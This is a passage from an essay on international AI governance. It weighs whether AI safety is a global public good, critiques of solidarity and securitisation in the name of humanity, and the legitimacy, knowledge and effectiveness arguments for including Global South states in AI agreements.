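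Blomquist and colleagues trace how the idea of global public goods reached AI. The Chinese report "AI Safety as Global Public Goods" appeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. Two months later, a group of Chinese and Western scientists declared in Venice that the global nature of the risks made it "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". That same month, 21 researchers and policy specialists signed the Manhattan Declaration, which put more weight on shared scientific knowledge of AI.

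Economics explains why markets and single governments may supply too little safety. Suppose a set of tests costs $10 million and would spare each of 100 countries $1 million in expected damage. The countries would gain $100 million in total, but none would gain enough to justify paying for the tests alone, and each would prefer that another country pay. In general, the tests are worth having if the total benefit *b*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b*<sub>n</sub> exceeds the cost *c*, but country *i* will pay for them alone only if *b*<sub>i</sub> exceeds *c*.

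Now suppose one of the countries has more computers to protect and stands to lose $15 million. It will pay for the tests whatever the others do, and the other 99 will benefit for free. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might supply some AI safety this way while pursuing their own interests, but they warn that uncoordinated action could also speed up the race between those powers.

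That would be a public good provided without any solidarity. It would also let the country that pays decide what to test for, and a government spending its taxpayers' money will test for the harms that worry them. This is probably one reason safety institutes test for biological weapons more often than for mistranslated prescriptions.

Blomquist and colleagues also describe three ways of supplying a public good. In an *aggregate effort*, such as phasing out the gases that damaged the ozone layer, every contribution adds to the total. In a *weakest-link* problem, such as watching for new diseases, everyone is only as safe as the least protected place. In a *best-shot* problem, one success is enough, so it makes sense to concentrate money where a breakthrough is most likely. Finding a reliable way to prove that an AI system will behave as intended might be a best-shot problem.

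Poorer states are contributors in aggregate-effort problems, places to monitor in weakest-link problems, and recipients in best-shot problems. The facts about a technology can justify any of these roles without a judgement about anyone's standing. But AI safety has elements of all three problems, so someone has to choose which to emphasise, and the states that pay usually make that choice.

The label "public good" also describes the result of AI safety work better than the means of achieving it. People everywhere benefit if fewer AI systems fail dangerously. But a government can withhold test results, access to models and trained evaluators, and Blomquist and colleagues give reasons why it might. Research that makes a model easier to understand can also help its developer build a stronger one, so competing states may keep their safety research secret. The resources that members of the institutes'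 network share among themselves are therefore often closer to a club good.

### The argument in four steps

People who defend the existing institutions in the name of humanity rely on something like this argument:

1. Advanced AI endangers everyone.
2. People who share a danger owe one another help against it.
3. The existing safety institutions can act on behalf of everyone.
4. Their safety measures are therefore an expression of solidarity with all of humanity.

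The conclusion does not quite follow. Institutions that can act for everyone may still act only for the rich, so the argument also needs evidence that they do act for everyone. The first three steps are disputable too.

### Does AI endanger everyone?

In *Existential security* (2023), Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry, two British scholars of international politics, object to treating humanity as a single victim. Warnings that "our" inventions threaten "us" leave out who made the inventions, and can hide inequalities in who produces a danger and who is exposed to it. They add that ideas of who belongs to humanity have changed over time, since Europeans once classed some peoples as savages who belonged more to nature than to mankind. Tech Policy Press' *Minding the AI Power Gap* criticizes the discussion as dominated by "Doomsayers", who fear a rogue AI, and "Warriors", who see AI as a contest between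 states.

But the first step is only that everyone is in danger, not that the danger is equal. Some African researchers accept it too. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) start from what they call a "well-grounded" concern that today's methods, given ever more computing power and data, could produce highly capable AI whose goals conflict with human values, and that this could cause serious damage worldwide. Their agreement counts against the view that only people in rich countries believe in the danger, though it does not prove that the danger is real. The disagreement does not divide neatly by institution either, since Cecil Abungu and Hobson have both been affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

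The first step is therefore plausible in its modest form, but that form supports a weaker conclusion. People may not all have the same duties if they contribute to a danger and suffer from it to very different degrees.

### Does a shared danger create shared duties?

Covid-19 is a counterexample, because widespread fear of the virus produced little willingness among rich countries to wait their turn for vaccines. The Diplomatic Insight's *The Structural Exclusion of Global South from AI Governance*, an opinion article, describes how the virus seemed to put people in New York and Jakarta in the same position until vaccines arrived and rich countries got them first. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered its billionth only in January 2022.

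Defenders of cosmopolitan solidarity can say that rich governments had a duty and failed in it. This holds if the duty is a moral one, since a moral duty does not depend on whether others have kept theirs. But on Habermas's account, solidarity depends on confidence that others will reciprocate. Broken promises therefore damage solidarity more than they damage ordinary moral duties. A health minister who remembers the vaccine shortages of 2021 has good grounds to doubt that rich states would share a scarce defence against AI-assisted attacks.

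Smallpox eradication is a more hopeful precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union supported the same campaign during the Cold War, and the last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977. Each superpower had a selfish reason to help, since a traveller could bring the disease back, but people in Somalia benefited as much as people in Moscow. The case shows how much mutual advantage can achieve when no country is safe until all are. AI safety will work like this only for dangers that return to the countries that ignore them, which excludes harms such as a welfare algorithm wrongly cutting off families' benefits in one country.

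The second step also leaves out where the danger comes from. If a factory leaks poison into a river, the owner owes the villages downstream a repair as a matter of justice, not solidarity, and the villages owe the owner nothing for it. Similarly, if a few countries' companies create most of the danger from frontier AI, those countries have a duty to control it that Malawi does not share. Calling that duty solidarity wrongly suggests that fulfilling it is an act of generosity.

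Blomquist and colleagues similarly worry that calling AI safety a global public good could dilute the responsibility of the leading developers and states. They compare AI safety to climate policy, where rich nations created most of the problem and poorer ones feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries. In response, the UN's climate convention adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all states have duties but those that caused most of the damage have heavier ones. Bot Populi calls for applying the same principle to AI.

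Profit may be another source of duty. In a debate about the euro, the sociologist Claus Offe argued that Germany owed help to indebted countries because it had gained most from the common currency. Habermas, who sympathised, admitted that the principle was hard to spell out and that an opponent could always reply by proposing to leave the euro. That reply does not work for AI, because a hospital in Lilongwe cannot withdraw from a world in which someone else's model makes cyberattacks easier. The duty of those who profit from the model is therefore, if anything, clearer than Germany's was.

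So the second step is defensible if it holds that everyone owes everyone else some help, and that those who create or profit from the danger owe much more.

### Security in the name of humanity

Critics concentrate on the third step, the claim that existing institutions can act for everyone. Much of their concern is about securitisation, in which an appeal to survival seems to justify exceptional measures. The survival at stake is normally a state's. In 2020 the political scientist Nathan Sears proposed "existential security", a framework that would put humanity in the state's place. He thought the logic of security stayed the same whatever was being protected, and that using it could get the gravest risks treated with the urgency they deserved.

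Hobson and Corry credit Sears with the first explicit theory of security in the study of existential risk, but they doubt that the logic of security can be extended so easily from states to the whole planet. Governments developed their security practices to protect particular states against enemies, and officials who apply them globally may keep looking for enemies. Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats, which lead directly to harm, as when an army gathers at a border, from risks, which are conditions that might make harm possible later. Almost anything can be a risk, including a scientific paper, so a policy of exceptional measures against risks has no obvious limit. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" led him to consider surveillance of the entire planet.

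Hobson and Corry mainly ask whether existential security would protect humanity or "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Whoever defines humanity's survival and chooses how to secure it gains a sovereign's power. They think an elite at the top of the existing international hierarchy is most likely to hold that power.

The five-page commentary that raised this question in 2023 gave no case in which anyone had used AI safety in this way. Most of the safety institutes' work is also far from an emergency measure. For example, Singapore and its partners restricted no one's rights when they ran 699 prompts through two chatbots. The American order of June 2026, which cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models, was exceptional. But it was a national security measure, and it shows that a state may take such a step without appealing to humanity.

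The critics have a better example in a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs to prevent human extinction, under an international agreement with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, other states should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The halt would apply equally to every country, but only a few states could carry out such a strike, and they would hardly bomb one another's data centres as readily as those of a weaker country.

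The German jurist Carl Schmitt feared something close to this. In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), he adapted a remark by the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, writing that whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat. Schmitt argued that humanity cannot fight a war because it has no enemy on this planet, and that a state claiming to fight on its behalf takes the word for itself and denies it to the other side. The other side's soldiers then become enemies of mankind and may be treated with unlimited cruelty. Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933, but his argument does not depend on his character.

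Habermas answered Schmitt in a 1995 essay on Kant. He granted that it is dangerous for a government to judge its enemy by moral standards and then punish it directly. His remedy was a legal system with courts, fixed procedures and a right to be heard, so that the accuser does not also judge and punish. For AI, an independent body would have to hear from the country concerned before deciding whether a data centre had broken the rules. Yudkowsky's brief proposal did not describe such a body. Habermas's answer is therefore a much better defence of a cosmopolitan legal order, which does not yet exist for AI, than of states that act for humanity in the meantime.

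### Equal concern without an equal say

*Cosmos-Politanism*, by Bell and Taillandier, examines transhumanism, the belief that people should use science to improve human beings radically and eventually surpass them. It finds that transhumanists have disagreed about capitalism, states and much else over the past century, but that most have put humanity's interests above any nation's, and most have trusted an elite of scientists or entrepreneurs to identify those interests.

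In 1929 the British Marxist J. D. Bernal expected an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence" to lead mankind. The biologist Julian Huxley, who later popularised the word transhumanism and became UNESCO's first head, wanted to create a single world culture. His concern for all mankind evidently did not stop him from ranking peoples. He opposed Nazi race science, yet he wrote of "backward areas" that needed outsiders to civilise them, and in 1938 he signed a call for a democratic world federation under British leadership.

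Bostrom brought parts of this tradition into the study of AI. Bell and Taillandier report his view that the need to prevent humanity's destruction overrides the normal ban on violating a state's sovereignty. He has also imagined a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level, possibly an AI. It could "serve the interests of all the parties that have a say in its construction", but that formula gives little protection to a country with no say. Bostrom and two colleagues also saw advantages in avoiding large shifts of wealth and power as advanced AI arrives. Bell and Taillandier think this has conservative implications, although the same colleagues hoped for a fair distribution of the benefits afterwards.

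Ideas from these circles have influenced policy. Bell and Taillandier report that the foundation Open Philanthropy has put more than $300 million into AI safety since 2015, and they think Bostrom's work has partly shaped government debates. But a claim's origin does not make it false. A test that shows a model helping with a cyberattack is just as informative if its funder believes in colonising space. The Bletchley text also contains no proposal for anything like a singleton.

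The history is still useful because it separates two kinds of equality that are easy to confuse: equal weight for everyone's interests and equal authority for states and peoples. One can care about every human being equally and also think that a small group should decide for them all, but that arrangement is a hierarchy even if the motive is kind.

The charge of colonial thinking can also apply to Northerners who want to protect poor countries from technology, who can be as patronising as those who want to impose it on them. Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian-American futurist whom Bell and Taillandier study, complained in 1970 that many Western critics of technology wanted the East to stay "cross-legged and contemplative" while they themselves lived better. Nigeria's vice-president made a similar complaint about AI at the United Nations in 2026.

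Habermas's writing on Europe suggests how to judge institutions that decide for other people. He warned that officials in Brussels were building a union "for but not by the people". As governments cooperate more closely behind closed doors, he argued, voters find that foreign governments they never elected are deciding their fate. The network of AI safety institutes lacks even the elected parliament that the European Union has. But the institutes also need less democratic authority because they have less power. They bind nobody, while the European officials controlled budgets and debts. This defence will weaken if governments start making access to chips or models depend on the institutes' tests.

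Calhoun notes in *Imagining Solidarity* that people also lose their say because politicians often present globalisation as a force that nobody controls and to which citizens can only adapt. People talk about AI this way too. A government that believes the technology is coming regardless will ask for help adapting, and may never ask the countries that build it to build something else.

The third step therefore depends on what "on behalf of everyone" means. A state that builds a lighthouse acts on behalf of foreign sailors because they benefit from its light, but it does not represent them, and it would be odd for it to claim their consent. Safety institutes can likewise benefit everyone by publishing their findings, although the American institute has stopped publishing its research. No institute has the authority to speak for people outside its own country, and institutes cannot give one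 another that authority by agreement.

### Universal ethics and cultural imposition

Decolonial writers argue that colonial habits of thought outlasted colonial rule. The Argentine scholar Walter Mignolo, one of the best known, applied this argument to cosmopolitanism in an essay of 2000. He described a series of "global designs", including Christian mission, the civilising mission and market-led development, that people in one part of the world drew up for all of it. His own "critical cosmopolitanism" starts from the people subjected to these designs. He wanted a world in which many local ways of thinking meet as equals, and he called this aim "diversality".

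AI ethics is open to the same objection. In a 2020 count cited by the Carnegie Endowment, 58 per cent of 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good came from Europe and North America. Their principles, such as fairness and privacy, sound universal, but somebody has to decide what they mean in practice. If a model repeated ritual knowledge that an indigenous community keeps from outsiders, it would still pass a privacy test built around individual consent, because no individual's data would have leaked.

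Arthur Gwagwa and Warmhold Mollema discussed this kind of problem in a 2024 paper on the UN's Global Digital Compact. They warned of "cultural imposition", in which AI systems and laws carry one society's values into others, and of hermeneutical injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for when people cannot make a wrong understood because the shared vocabulary has no concept for it. The community with the ritual knowledge is in that position if the only word available is "privacy". Gwagwa and Mollema still wanted consensual global rules on the issues that societies share, rather than each region going its own way, because they thought rival systems of regulation would make domination more likely.

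Other critics object to the helper's role. The writer Teju Cole coined the phrase "white-savior industrial complex" in 2012 for aid that makes the giver feel good, ignores the giver's part in causing the problem and gives the recipients no say. A Bot Populi essay makes a related complaint about technology companies, which have begun to offer money and tools as rich governments cut their aid. For example, OpenAI started a $50 million fund for non-profits in 2025. The essay quotes Anthropic as saying that its social projects serve its "broader work in AI development" because the lessons carry over, and infers that the South has become a testing ground.

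Anthropic's admission of self-interest is less damaging than the essay suggests. Under Habermas's definition, people can act in solidarity and also serve their own long-term interests, and a company that admits its interest is easier to bargain with than one that claims to have none. A greater weakness of such schemes is the company's control over them. The company decides who gets help, for what and for how long, and recipients can never claim that help as a right, so the schemes are charity or marketing even when they do a lot of good.

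The charge of cultural imposition can also shield a government from objections to how it treats its own citizens. Suppose a government asks developers to make their chatbots report users who discuss homosexuality, saying that local values require it. A developer who refuses imposes a foreign standard on the government but protects citizens from being reported. Those citizens also belong to the culture, and nobody asked them what its values are. A decolonial critic can consistently take their side, because Mignolo's approach begins with the people whom the powerful exclude, who need not be the people running the state.

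### The cosmopolitan reply

Cosmopolitans can reply that nearly all of these critics assume what cosmopolitans believe. Letting a few states decide for humanity is wrong only if the people those states overlook matter as much as anyone else. Hobson and Corry express this belief when they end by hoping for a politics that values "all lives, past, present and even future". Bot Populi's essay appeals to human rights and a common conscience.

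The cosmopolitan's reply shows that the critics also believe all human beings have equal worth, but it establishes little more than that. A person can hold this belief and still want national parliaments or regional bodies to keep making decisions about AI. Equal worth is a reason to object both to a club of rich states and to a world authority that ignored its weaker members. The reply fails against someone who denies equal worth, but few people in this debate do so openly.

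Another reply is that the abuse of an ideal does not refute it. Rulers have also committed crimes in the name of justice and peace, and we have not given up either ideal. In *A political constitution for the pluralist world society?*, Habermas argues that the cosmopolitan project had no worse a chance after the illegal invasion of Iraq than in 1945. He admits that the chances were not good, but notes that Kant's idea took more than a century to reach the political agenda, with the League of Nations.

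The reply is sound as a defence of ideals but weaker as a defence of government powers. If governments have repeatedly used a certain kind of authority against weaker peoples, that is evidence that the next government will do the same. Hobson and Corry rightly speak of humanity's "bad track record" here. One can believe that everyone matters equally and still refuse to let any state use force on the basis of that belief.

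### What solidarity without ranks would require

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until detectors in Sweden had picked up the radiation. Within five months, states had agreed a convention on early notification. It requires a state that has a nuclear accident to promptly warn any other country that might be affected, rich or poor, friend or enemy. The nuclear powers kept the privilege of choosing whether to give warning of accidents involving nuclear weapons.

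A similar rule for AI would be a modest but real form of solidarity. If a developer or an institute found that a model could disable hospital systems, its government would have to warn every state that runs those systems, under the same conditions. It could warn some states earlier, since details leak and some countries need more time to repair their software, but the order would depend on each country's exposure and how well it protects the information, not on whether it is an ally. Malawi would then have a right to a warning. Habermas describes the same change in the history of the welfare state, where claims to solidarity became legal rights.

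The duties would also have to be mutual, which is harder when one side has so much more than the other, but the two sides need not contribute the same things. Kenyan annotators who find that a model's safeguards fail in Kiswahili also help protect Americans from attackers who would exploit the gap. Poorer states can report incidents and refuse to host companies trying to escape stricter rules elsewhere. The countries whose firms build frontier models would carry most of the burden, because they create most of the danger.

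Emergency powers would need limits that apply to strong and weak states alike. A government that cut off access to a model would have to give its reasons, set an end date and restore access in an order it could justify to the people affected. In 2026, the United States restored access for its own organisations first, which may have been defensible as national policy but hardly showed solidarity with anyone else.

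*Cosmopolitanism and Secularism* suggests that cosmopolitan solidarity may work better as a set of connections across differences than as a search for what all people have in common. Applied to safety tests, this could mean that every institute checks a short list of dangers and each region writes further lists that the others agree to take seriously, so members would not have to agree about everything. A developer would then have to answer for a model that translates the name of an antibiotic as an insecticide, as well as for one that helps with a cyberattack.

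Solidarity of this kind would also place obligations on Southern governments. Habermas argued that the indebted countries of the euro area could ask for help only if they were willing to hand over some sovereignty in return. A state that wants early warnings and a share of the test results would likewise have to report its own failures, protect the information others share with it and accept inspection of any frontier model it builds. India, which claims a right to develop its own models, would have to submit them to the same tests it wants American models to pass.

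## Arguments for and against including more states

A government may have reasons to include Malawi in an AI agreement even if it feels no solidarity with it. Supporters of wider inclusion appeal to legitimacy, knowledge and effectiveness, often without distinguishing between them. But an argument may justify letting a state speak without justifying giving it a vote, and it may apply only to some states, such as India but not Fiji.

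### The argument from legitimacy

1. People should have a say in decisions that seriously affect them.
2. Decisions about frontier AI seriously affect people in nearly every country.
3. A national government is an acceptable channel for its people's say.

If all three premises hold, nearly every government should have a say in decisions about frontier AI. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* expresses the first premise in the slogan "nothing about us without us". Podar, Baffour and colleagues, who are Encode Justice campaigners from nine countries, wrote the paper for the 2025 Paris summit.

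In 2023, Tech Policy Press contrasted the 1.3 billion people in the countries that held most of the discussion with the 6.7 billion in low- and middle-income countries. The contrast overstates the exclusion, because the larger figure includes about 2.8 billion people in China and India, which both attended the Bletchley summit. That still leaves nearly 4 billion people, most of them in countries that had no delegate there.

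The principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to apply. An American interest-rate decision affects borrowers in Ghana, yet few people think Ghana should vote at the Federal Reserve. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle, taken strictly, would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. Some philosophers therefore limit it to people whom a rule binds. On this narrower principle, Ghana has a weak claim to vote on rules for training runs that nobody in Ghana could carry out, but a strong claim to vote on the conditions a country must meet before it can buy chips, because those conditions constrain how Ghana governs itself. The argument therefore supports a voice for every state, and a vote for those on which a rule imposes duties or conditions.

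A practical argument for inclusion is that exclusion makes states less willing to comply. Podar and colleagues warn that governments will dismiss an agreement made without the South as neo-colonial. Abungu and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on "apparent bystanders", add that countries which have to fight for a voice become suspicious of the result. They also expect exclusion to anger citizens of rich countries, some of which have large immigrant communities from the South.

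Podar and colleagues cite the Global Compact for Migration, a non-binding 2018 UN agreement that several governments abandoned, as a precedent. It is weak support for their case because every UN member could take part in the negotiations, yet five states (the United States, Hungary, Poland, the Czech Republic and Israel) voted against the compact. Wide participation may be necessary for wide consent, but it was not sufficient in this case.

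A vote also matters less if the voters do not control the technology. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) reviews a 600-page book on AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas and complains that its more than 400 uses of "we" obscure who holds power, since a few private companies decide what to build, how quickly, and when to release it. Malawi's vote would affect those companies only through the governments that have authority over them.

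### The argument from knowledge

1. AI systems fail in different ways in different places.
2. People who live with a failure often notice it before the system's makers do.
3. Rule-makers who lack this evidence will leave some failures out of their rules.

Rule-makers should therefore get evidence from the countries they now leave out. Podar and colleagues give the example of the Millennium Villages Project, a development aid project that encouraged farmers in sub-Saharan Africa to plant maize to improve food supplies. The farmers struggled to sell their surplus because markets were far away, and many had too little water for the crop. The farmers could presumably have predicted both problems.

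Kenya's mobile-money service M-PESA is a better example for AI. It lifted an estimated 194,000 households, 2 per cent of the country's total, out of poverty, but it also exposed customers to new kinds of fraud and to opaque prices. Kenyan regulators have therefore dealt with digital fraud against people who never had a bank account, which few European regulators have done. Kenya's team later wrote the fraud tasks for the safety institutes' joint test of AI agents.

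The argument does not show that a government has to take part. Podar and colleagues also cite facial recognition errors on darker skin. Some of the best-known evidence of these errors came from two researchers in the United States, who in 2018 tested commercial systems on photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three Nordic countries. No African government took part. A rich state could similarly hire Kiswahili speakers to test its models without giving Kenya a say.

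One reply is that outsiders have to know which question to ask, and nobody had asked the maize farmers about the road to market. Another is that an employer can ignore the people it hires. The argument therefore supports giving states the capacity to produce evidence and enough voice that others have to answer it. It doesn't support giving them a vote, since a finding about Kiswahili is just as true if Kenya can't vote. It also favours including a variety of states over including all of them, because once Kenya has supplied the Kiswahili tests, Tanzania's would add less.

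### The argument from effectiveness

1. Dangerous AI can harm people in other countries wherever someone builds it.
2. Developers who dislike a rule can move their work to a country without it.
3. Countries outside an agreement are more likely to lack the rule.

One argument for including more states is that leaving countries out makes everyone less safe, including the members. Abungu and colleagues open by quoting the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, who wrote that global AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology".

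Podar and colleagues offer two precedents. In the 1980s and 1990s, companies shipped toxic waste from rich countries to poorer ones with weaker environmental laws, until governments agreed on the Basel Convention to control the trade. In 2008, Chinese producers sold milk contaminated with melamine, an industrial chemical. The milk harmed more than 300,000 children, and 24 countries banned the products.

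The waste trade supports the second premise, although the United States never ratified the convention, so powerful states can also leave gaps in a regime. The milk scandal gives weaker support. China already belonged to the UN's food standards body, which suggests that membership cannot replace inspectors. Nearly all the sick children were in China, and other countries could protect themselves by banning imports, but they would find it much harder to keep out an AI model that anyone can download.

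### Testing the argument with numbers

Suppose, as an illustration, that 20 states stay outside an agreement and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of hosting dangerous AI development over some period. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 per cent, by the formula used earlier for nuclear detonations. If ten of them join and the rules fully prevent such development there, the chance falls to about 40 per cent.

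The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption about the 20 states | Chance that at least one hosts dangerous development |
|---|---|
| Each has an independent 5% chance | 64% |
| All join, but this only cuts each state's chance to 2% | 33% |
| Only three have the chips, power and engineers; the rest have no chance | 14% |
| One shared cause leads all of them to host it, or none | 5% |
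| One determined developer is certain to choose exactly one of them, at random | 100% |

Few states can host frontier training, so three is a more realistic figure than 20. On that assumption, including the other 17 would change nothing.

In the last two rows, each state still has a 5 per cent chance of dangerous development, but the chances are no longer independent. In one, the risks share a cause, such as a cheap new training method that suddenly makes dangerous development possible everywhere, so 20 outsiders are barely more dangerous than one. In the other, a developer is looking for a haven and needs only one. If ten of the 20 states join, the developer chooses among the other ten, and the danger stays at 100 per cent until the last state joins. Getting one more state to sign therefore helps a lot if developers stay where they are, but very little if they can move easily and other havens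 remain.

How easily AI developers can move abroad depends partly on their home governments. American law can apply to American companies abroad, and Abungu and colleagues concede that American regulation is probably the main way to control what those companies train in foreign data centres. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore cover most frontier development without including any third country. It would still not cover developers based elsewhere or anyone who modifies a freely available model.

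The effectiveness argument is the weakest argument for giving states a say in the rules, because a state could close the gap by adopting rules that others wrote. India can demand a vote because the other members would lose a lot if it refused to adopt the rules, whereas they would lose almost nothing if Fiji refused.

### Four ways Southern states could matter

In December 2023, Abungu and colleagues tried to show that more countries resemble India than most people assume. Some of their four claims have held up better than others.

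Some Southern countries could host the computers that train highly capable AI. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, the best of which ranked 75th in the world. Foreign companies could also rent space in Southern data centres, because training, unlike answering users' questions, does not have to happen near customers. Abungu and colleagues wanted governments to require reports of large training runs and to inspect data centres at random.

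This still holds in 2026, but for fewer countries than the paper implied. The paper put the minimum size of a data centre that could train the most capable models at 10 megawatts. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, such a centre holds about 7,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for the American chip caps, those chips would need about 13 months for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is longer than frontier developers wait. India remains a plausible site, since Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than 1,000 megawatts there over ten years. Cai and Guan (2026) point out in *The Differentiated Global South* that the Gulf states are plausible too, because they have energy and state investment funds. Their report counts about 260 data centres of any size in all of Africa, against more than 4,400 in the United States.

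Abungu and colleagues also thought that countries like India were unlikely to face a ban on the best chips. Just over a year later, the United States issued a rule capping exports of these chips to India, but soon abandoned it.

Developers use human feedback to improve AI models. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, then trains the first model to score well on the second. Workers in Southern countries did much of this comparison work, including in Kenya, where one contractor reportedly paid $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggested higher minimum wages, better psychological support and taxes on the contractors. These measures would protect workers and make highly capable AI more expensive to build.

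People who give feedback on AI models should be paid properly because they deserve it, but raising the cost of their work looks like a weak way to slow AI. A thousand workers at $15 a day cost $3.75 million for a year of 250 working days, and tripling their pay would add $7.5 million. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to figures in Cai and Guan. Contractors could also move the work to another country. Abungu and colleagues foresaw that feedback from AI systems might replace some of the workers, and developers now also train models on mathematics and programming problems that software can check. Human feedback is also one of the methods that make models refuse harmful requests, so a tax on it could discourage safety work.

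Anyone can fine-tune an open model by training it further on a small amount of data, which is much cheaper than building one. In 2023, researchers made the chatbot Vicuna by fine-tuning one of Meta's models on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT, and GPT-4 rated its answers at 92 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. More careful tests showed that such imitations mostly copied the larger model's style, but another model, Orca, improved more by learning from explanations. Abungu and colleagues named India and Singapore as having the skills to fine-tune models, and feared that someone could make a dangerous version of a future open model.

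This claim remains true, because fine-tuning costs little and developers still publish capable models. But it now applies to nearly any country with good programmers, in the North or the South, so it gives Southern states no special importance. The country where a company first releases a model matters more than the many countries where someone might alter it.

Coalitions of Global South states have changed international rules before. A 1994 trade agreement required 20-year patents on medicines. As HIV/AIDS spread, African governments, joined by Brazil, India and others, pressed for exceptions. In 2001, World Trade Organization members confirmed that a government could let other companies make a patented medicine without the owner's consent, and in 2003 they allowed countries without drug factories to import such medicines. India had a similar success in the 2015 Paris climate negotiations,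 where countries agreed that rich countries should lead in cutting emissions.

Southern states still have this weight in 2026, at least at the United Nations. But in both cases they won exemptions or lighter duties for themselves, which is easier than making powerful states accept stricter ones. Abungu and colleagues recognise that governments may support weak international AI rules, and relax their own privacy and labour laws to attract developers, if they come to believe that highly capable AI is essential to development. Nigeria's speech at the General Assembly in September 2026 came close to that view. Someone who cares only about strict rules therefore has reason both to want inclusion and to fear it. Abungu and colleagues propose inviting these governments early and holding training conferences on the risks. That is reasonable if the conferences also let Southern officials question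 the organisers' assumptions.

### Slow forums and weak commitments

The formula used above for gaps also shows a disadvantage of large forums. If each member of a consensus body has an independent 2 per cent chance of blocking a text, a group of 10 fails to agree 18 per cent of the time, and a group of 190 fails 98 per cent of the time. In practice, diplomats avoid failure by weakening the text until nobody objects.

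Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, writes that at the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious institution. He argues that major changes to the international order usually follow a crisis, as the United Nations followed the Second World War. Maas sees more promise in small, like-minded groups that first agree on a norm that others may later adopt.

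Small groups have not done much better on AI so far. The G7's code of conduct and the Bletchley Declaration are both voluntary. Rich states agreed on them quickly, partly because they were committing to so little.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which Chesterman calls arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history, suggests a compromise. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed it on the day it opened in 1987. Poorer countries got ten extra years to meet most of the limits, and in 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay these countries' costs. China and India, which had held out for such help, then joined, and eventually every UN member did. A small group can therefore start quickly if it is willing to negotiate terms with those who join later. However, industry could soon replace most of the chemicals the protocol banned, an advantage that AI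 lacks.

### Governments that do not speak for their people

A government that uses AI to watch its critics will not represent those critics in a debate on surveillance. This objection undermines the third premise of the legitimacy argument, and it applies to some of the governments most eager for a larger role.

The objection that some governments don't speak for their citizens also applies to existing participants. China and Saudi Arabia both attended the Bletchley summit, and no one tested whether they spoke for theirs. Excluding a repressive government does not give its people a voice. On some subjects, such as keeping hospitals working, the government's interests are close enough to theirs for it to represent them.

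A government's vote may not reflect its people's consent, which is a reason to include other voices alongside governments. The International Labour Organization partly addresses this problem. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, and each votes separately, so a country's workers can oppose its government. An AI body could give similar votes to delegates from civil society. But governments nominate the delegates, and where the state controls the unions, the workers' delegate may not be independent.

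### Seats without capacity

Cai and Guan argue that inclusion depends less on taking part in international discussions than on "capability provision". In their view, a country is structurally included when it can evaluate models, regulate what its ministries buy, build datasets and get computing power.

Some of this capability is cheap to provide. Cai and Guan want three to five certified technical regulators in each of the least developed countries within three years. With a little over 40 such countries, that is about 120 to 220 people, fewer than attend a typical meeting of the ISO/IEC committee on AI. Other parts cost far more, such as shared computing centres in every region, each with at least 10,000 advanced chips. The report also recommends contracts that let governments change supplier and take their data with them.

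Podar and colleagues address their recommendations to Northern governments and group them under five objectives:

- **Safety institutes in the South**, beginning with a feasibility study within six months, then fellowships, joint emergency plans and safety procedures adapted to local conditions.
- **A moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons**, supported by technical workshops, regional risk assessments and tools to detect the weapons.
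- **AI for development**, with practical guidelines and a safety audit before an aid agency deploys a system.
- **Human rights**, with impact assessments before deployment and early access for Southern governments to safety reports.
- **Language and culture**, with joint evaluations and tests of whether Northern regulations would work in Southern conditions.

The five objectives offer Southern states almost entirely help, information or expertise. None gives them a vote, although the report argues for including them on grounds of legitimacy as well as knowledge. It suggests consulting absent governments after each summit, and says they may have been absent because they were not invited, lacked the staff or were not interested in the agenda. Technical training would solve only the lack of staff.

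A seat can help a state build capacity, so the two are less separate than the objection implies. Kenya joined the network of safety institutes before it had built much of an institute, and membership gave its team tests to work on. Having a seat can also help a state hold others to their promises. Tech Policy Press proposes an AI version of Gavi, the vaccine alliance that has immunised nearly 900 million children, but notes that rich countries have fallen billions of dollars short of their climate-finance pledges. A state that gives up its claim to a vote in return for training and computing power may not receive them, and would then have no vote to help it press for them.

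### A South with many interests

Cai and Guan sort Southern states and regional bodies into four types, according to what they can do and what they want from AI governance.

| Type | Examples | Main aim | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana | Better farming, health care and schools | Strategies without the money or computers to carry them out |
| Rule-balancing | Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam | Flexible regional guidelines | Guidelines that bind nobody |
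| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, UAE, Saudi Arabia | Their own rules and computing power | Speaking for the South while competing for themselves |
| External-embedding | Fiji, Costa Rica, most Caribbean states | Ready-made rules from outside | Paying to comply before they have an AI industry |

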